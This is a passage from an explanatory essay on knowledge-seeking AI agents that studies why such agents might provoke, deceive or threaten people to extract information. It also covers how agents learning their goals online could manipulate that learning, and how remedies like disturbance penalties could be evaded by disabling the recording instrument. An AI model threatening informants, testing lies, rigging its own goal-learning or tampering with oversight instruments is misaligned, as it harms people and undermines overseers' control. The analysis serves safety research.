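Provocation can also be much gentler. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) built a robot that helps a person cook one of 30 recipes without being told which. The two take turns, one action at a time. The robot looks for "critical decision points", where people with different goals would act differently next.

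Suppose a robot is helping a person cook, and the ingredients on the table would suit either a salad or a stew. The robot fetches the remaining ingredients that both dishes need, rather than putting the kale in a bowl, which would be wrong for a stew. The person then has no shared preparation left to do, and reveals which dish they are making by putting the kale in the bowl or the pan.

In simulation, a meal took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a mistake. The robot and its simulated partner needed 0.70 extra steps. They needed 7.02 extra steps with a version of Sadigh and colleagues' method, which maximises information gain but also rewards actions that fit the most likely recipe. Ghose and colleagues explain that this method tends to commit to specific actions too early, such as fetching an onion when the person is making a smoothie. The result depends partly on how they adapted that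 method to cooking and weighted the two aims in their own, but it shows that putting a lot of weight on gaining information can make a robot a poor helper.

The researchers used the same idea in a game of hide-and-seek. The seeker robot lets the hider see it, which makes the hider flee towards a place where the possible routes divide. The seeker then moves out of view, and the hider resumes its route, which reveals where it is going. With real robots, the seeker caught the hider in 27 time steps on average. Exploring at random took 39 steps longer, and simply approaching the hider took 24 steps longer.

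The human was a program in the simulations and one of the researchers in the trials with real robots, so the study provides no evidence on what people think of a robot that steers them like this, or on whether they would notice.

### What manipulating an informant can mean

None of these robots is a knowledge-seeking agent, since each also has a task or a safety rule. But a knowledge-seeking agent would have the same reason to provoke people, because an action is worth taking for information if the agent's hypotheses disagree about how people will respond. A more capable agent would also have more ways to provoke them.

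Asking is often the easiest way to learn about someone. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025), a language model rewarded for finding out what type of user it is talking to learns to ask about this in its first turn. Such questions are harmless, but if the reward depended only on getting the answer, the model would earn just as much by tricking the user into giving it.

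Threats can also yield information, though usually less than a willing answer. Suppose an informant knows which of two rooms holds an object, and the agent considers them equally likely. A truthful answer gives the agent 1 bit. If a frightened informant tells the truth nine times out of ten, his answer gives 0.53 bits, and if he says whatever he thinks will end the threats, it gives none. An agent that understood this would prefer willing informants to frightened ones, but it would still have a motive to threaten people who would otherwise say nothing, and to deceive people who would talk to a friend but not to a machine. Emmons and colleagues' assistant had a similar motive when it disguised a computer to find out which type its user preferred.

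Another danger grows as the agent learns about ordinary life, because more of what it has left to learn about people lies in situations that nobody would choose to be in. After years of watching people go to work and cook dinner, it can predict most of what they do on an ordinary day. Its remaining hypotheses make the same predictions about ordinary days, but they may still make different predictions about what people would do in a month-long blackout, or if they believed that the government had fallen. The agent can wait for such situations to arise or cause them.

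A knowledge-seeking AI could also make people differ more. Suppose it wants to know how sleep affects memory. If it makes one group sleep four hours and another twelve, the difference in sleep is four times as large as between people who sleep seven hours and people who sleep nine. As long as the effect is proportional to that difference, the AI can measure it equally well with a sixteenth of the people. Alexander's half-miserable control group would be efficient for the same reason.

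The entropy-seeker would also gain from making people erratic, but the information-seeker would gain only if it could discover what caused the erratic behaviour.

### Answers the agent has written itself

A knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing by manipulating people into saying what it has scripted. If an informant will give the same answer whichever hypothesis is true, that answer doesn't change the agent's beliefs. Similarly, a car that took over the other driver's brakes would see her slow down but learn nothing about whether she was paying attention. For the same reason, the delusion box is of little use to an agent that wants only to learn.

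The agent can still gain information by finding out whether its scripts work. If it has two equally likely hypotheses, one under which a certain lie is sure to convince people and one under which it is sure to fail, telling the lie is worth 1 bit. Once the agent can predict the result, it learns nothing more from testing the lie. But it then has a tested way of deceiving people, which it can use to get them to disclose other things.

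A robot can also be rewarded for scripting a person's behavior if the designer scores the wrong kind of uncertainty. Sadigh and colleagues assume that a driver's attention stays the same throughout. Suppose instead that a blast of the horn makes any driver attentive. After honking, the car's uncertainty about the driver's current state would fall from 1 bit to zero, and the formula would credit the car with a full bit even though it never found out whether she had been distracted. A better score would measure what the car learned about her state just before the horn.

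The problem is more general, because people behave differently when others study them. Feng (2026) points out in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that a vehicle that talks to its driver and adapts to the response helps shape the behaviour it observes. Established findings about drivers may therefore not apply to people driving such a vehicle.

### When the answer decides the goal

An agent that learns its goal from people has an interest in what they say. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) argues that the conflict between learning future values and following current ones gives the agent a motive to manipulate the learning process.

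*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker would earn the child 10 points and becoming a doctor 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it does better to ask the mother, because her answer sets an easier goal even though it teaches the child nothing.

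The researchers turned the story into a small grid in which each move loses the agent 0.1 points. An agent that already knew the mother would say "banker" still walked over to ask her before collecting the money, because its learning process didn't count the goal as settled until it had heard her answer. It scored 9.5, but would have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money. An information-seeker would never make that trip, because the answer would give it 0 bits of information.

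When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them. Without asking, it could treat the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it took the banker's money and expected a score of 4.9. Under the goal its parents would have given it, it scored −0.1, while going straight to the doctor's stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if what the agent learns depends only on facts about its environment that its actions cannot change. In symbols:

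P(goal | history) = Σ w(ν) × P(goal | ν)

As before, each ν is a hypothesis about the environment and w(ν) is its current probability, given the history of what the agent has done and seen. The term P(goal | ν) is the chance that a goal is the right one if that hypothesis is true. It is fixed in advance, so the agent's actions can reveal which goal is right but cannot make a goal right. Armstrong's earlier forum post *Uninfluenceable learning agents* expresses the same idea as dependence on an outside fact that the agent has no control over. Two instructions show the difference:

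- Pursue the goal somebody wrote in this envelope an hour ago. (Uninfluenceable, because the agent can only read it.)
- Pursue the goal this envelope contains an hour from now. (Influenceable, because the agent can write its own.)

The definition rules out more than shifting the odds. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, and the mother's answer is the right one. The agent can't shift the odds of "banker", because they are the same whichever parent it asks. The process is still influenceable, because the agent chooses whose answer counts. The father is closer, so the agent asks him and expects to score 5.2. It scores only 2.45 on average because he is sometimes wrong, while always asking the mother would score 5.0.

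A designer can make any such process uninfluenceable by defining it in terms of what would have happened without the agent's interference. For example, the agent could pursue the goal people would have written in the envelope if they had never switched it on. The agent can still write its own note, but it learns nothing from that note about what people would have written.

### Honest answers, harmful questions

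Uninfluenceable learning removes the agent's motive to bias an answer, but it doesn't limit what the agent may do to get one. Suppose the envelope from an hour ago is in a safe, and only one person knows the combination. The agent could threaten her until she opened the safe. The threat would not change what was written in the envelope, so the learning process would still be uninfluenceable.

The version about what people would have written is no safer in this respect. An agent could not change that fact, but it could try to learn it by interrogating the people concerned, reading their private letters or putting similar people through the same decision many times.

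A knowledge-seeking agent with fixed hypotheses about its environment is good and dangerous in much the same way, since it seeks true answers but its score doesn't count the harm that getting them does to anyone else.

### What a remedy would have to specify

One remedy is to give the agent credit only for information that people volunteer. The agent would still learn from everything else, but that information would not count towards its score. This would give it some reason not to steal. If it broke into an archive, it would get no credit for the contents, and none if people offered them later, because it would already know them. But if people were never going to share the archive, the agent would lose no credit by stealing it, and what it learned there might help it get credited information elsewhere.

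The designer would also have to define "volunteering". Someone who talks because the agent has cut off her electricity is not a volunteer, and someone who talks because the agent has spent months making her lonely probably isn't either. Armstrong and colleagues leave a simpler version of this problem open, which is how to define "asking" and "parent" for an agent that is supposed to learn by asking a parent.

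Charging the agent for disturbing people looks easier, since Sadigh and colleagues' car already loses points for getting too close to a collision. With a charge, an action is worth:

bits gained − price × disturbance

The designer has to choose how heavily to penalize disturbance, how to measure it, and what baseline to compare it with, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The car's penalty covers collisions, so startling a driver who stays safe adds little to it. Asking people is one way to measure other kinds of disturbance. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), people who drove alongside a merging robot car in a simulator rated their comfort, tension and trust, and how well they could anticipate the car. But an agent scored on such ratings would have a reason to influence them.

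The limit on total information helps in setting the penalty for a death. An agent whose prior has an entropy of 100 bits never expects to gain more than 100 bits in its life, so a penalty of 101 bits would outweigh anything it could expect to learn from an action certain to kill someone. But for an action with a 1% chance of killing someone, the average penalty would be only 1.01 bits, and a good experiment might yield more than that. Raising the penalty to 10,100 bits would rule out that experiment, but it would also make the agent avoid any action with even a tiny risk to people, such as driving past them. If the agent's prior had infinite entropy, no finite penalty would be guaranteed to be enough.

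A charge also brings back the problem of forgery, because the agent could avoid charges by disabling the instrument that records them. The designer would have to protect that instrument or base the charge on something the agent could not alter.

Another approach, based on Ghose and colleagues' cooking robot, is to let the agent probe people only through actions that would help them whatever they wanted. Fetching a shared ingredient, for example, does no harm even if the robot has guessed the wrong recipe. The researchers had to give the robot every possible goal in advance, along with the ways a person might pursue each one. They also assumed that people act rationally, make no mistakes and don't change their minds halfway through. Listing every goal is feasible for 30 recipes in a model kitchen, but nobody has such a list for the rest of human life. A list is also not enough by itself, since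 the hide-and-seek robot had a similar one and used it to catch people.
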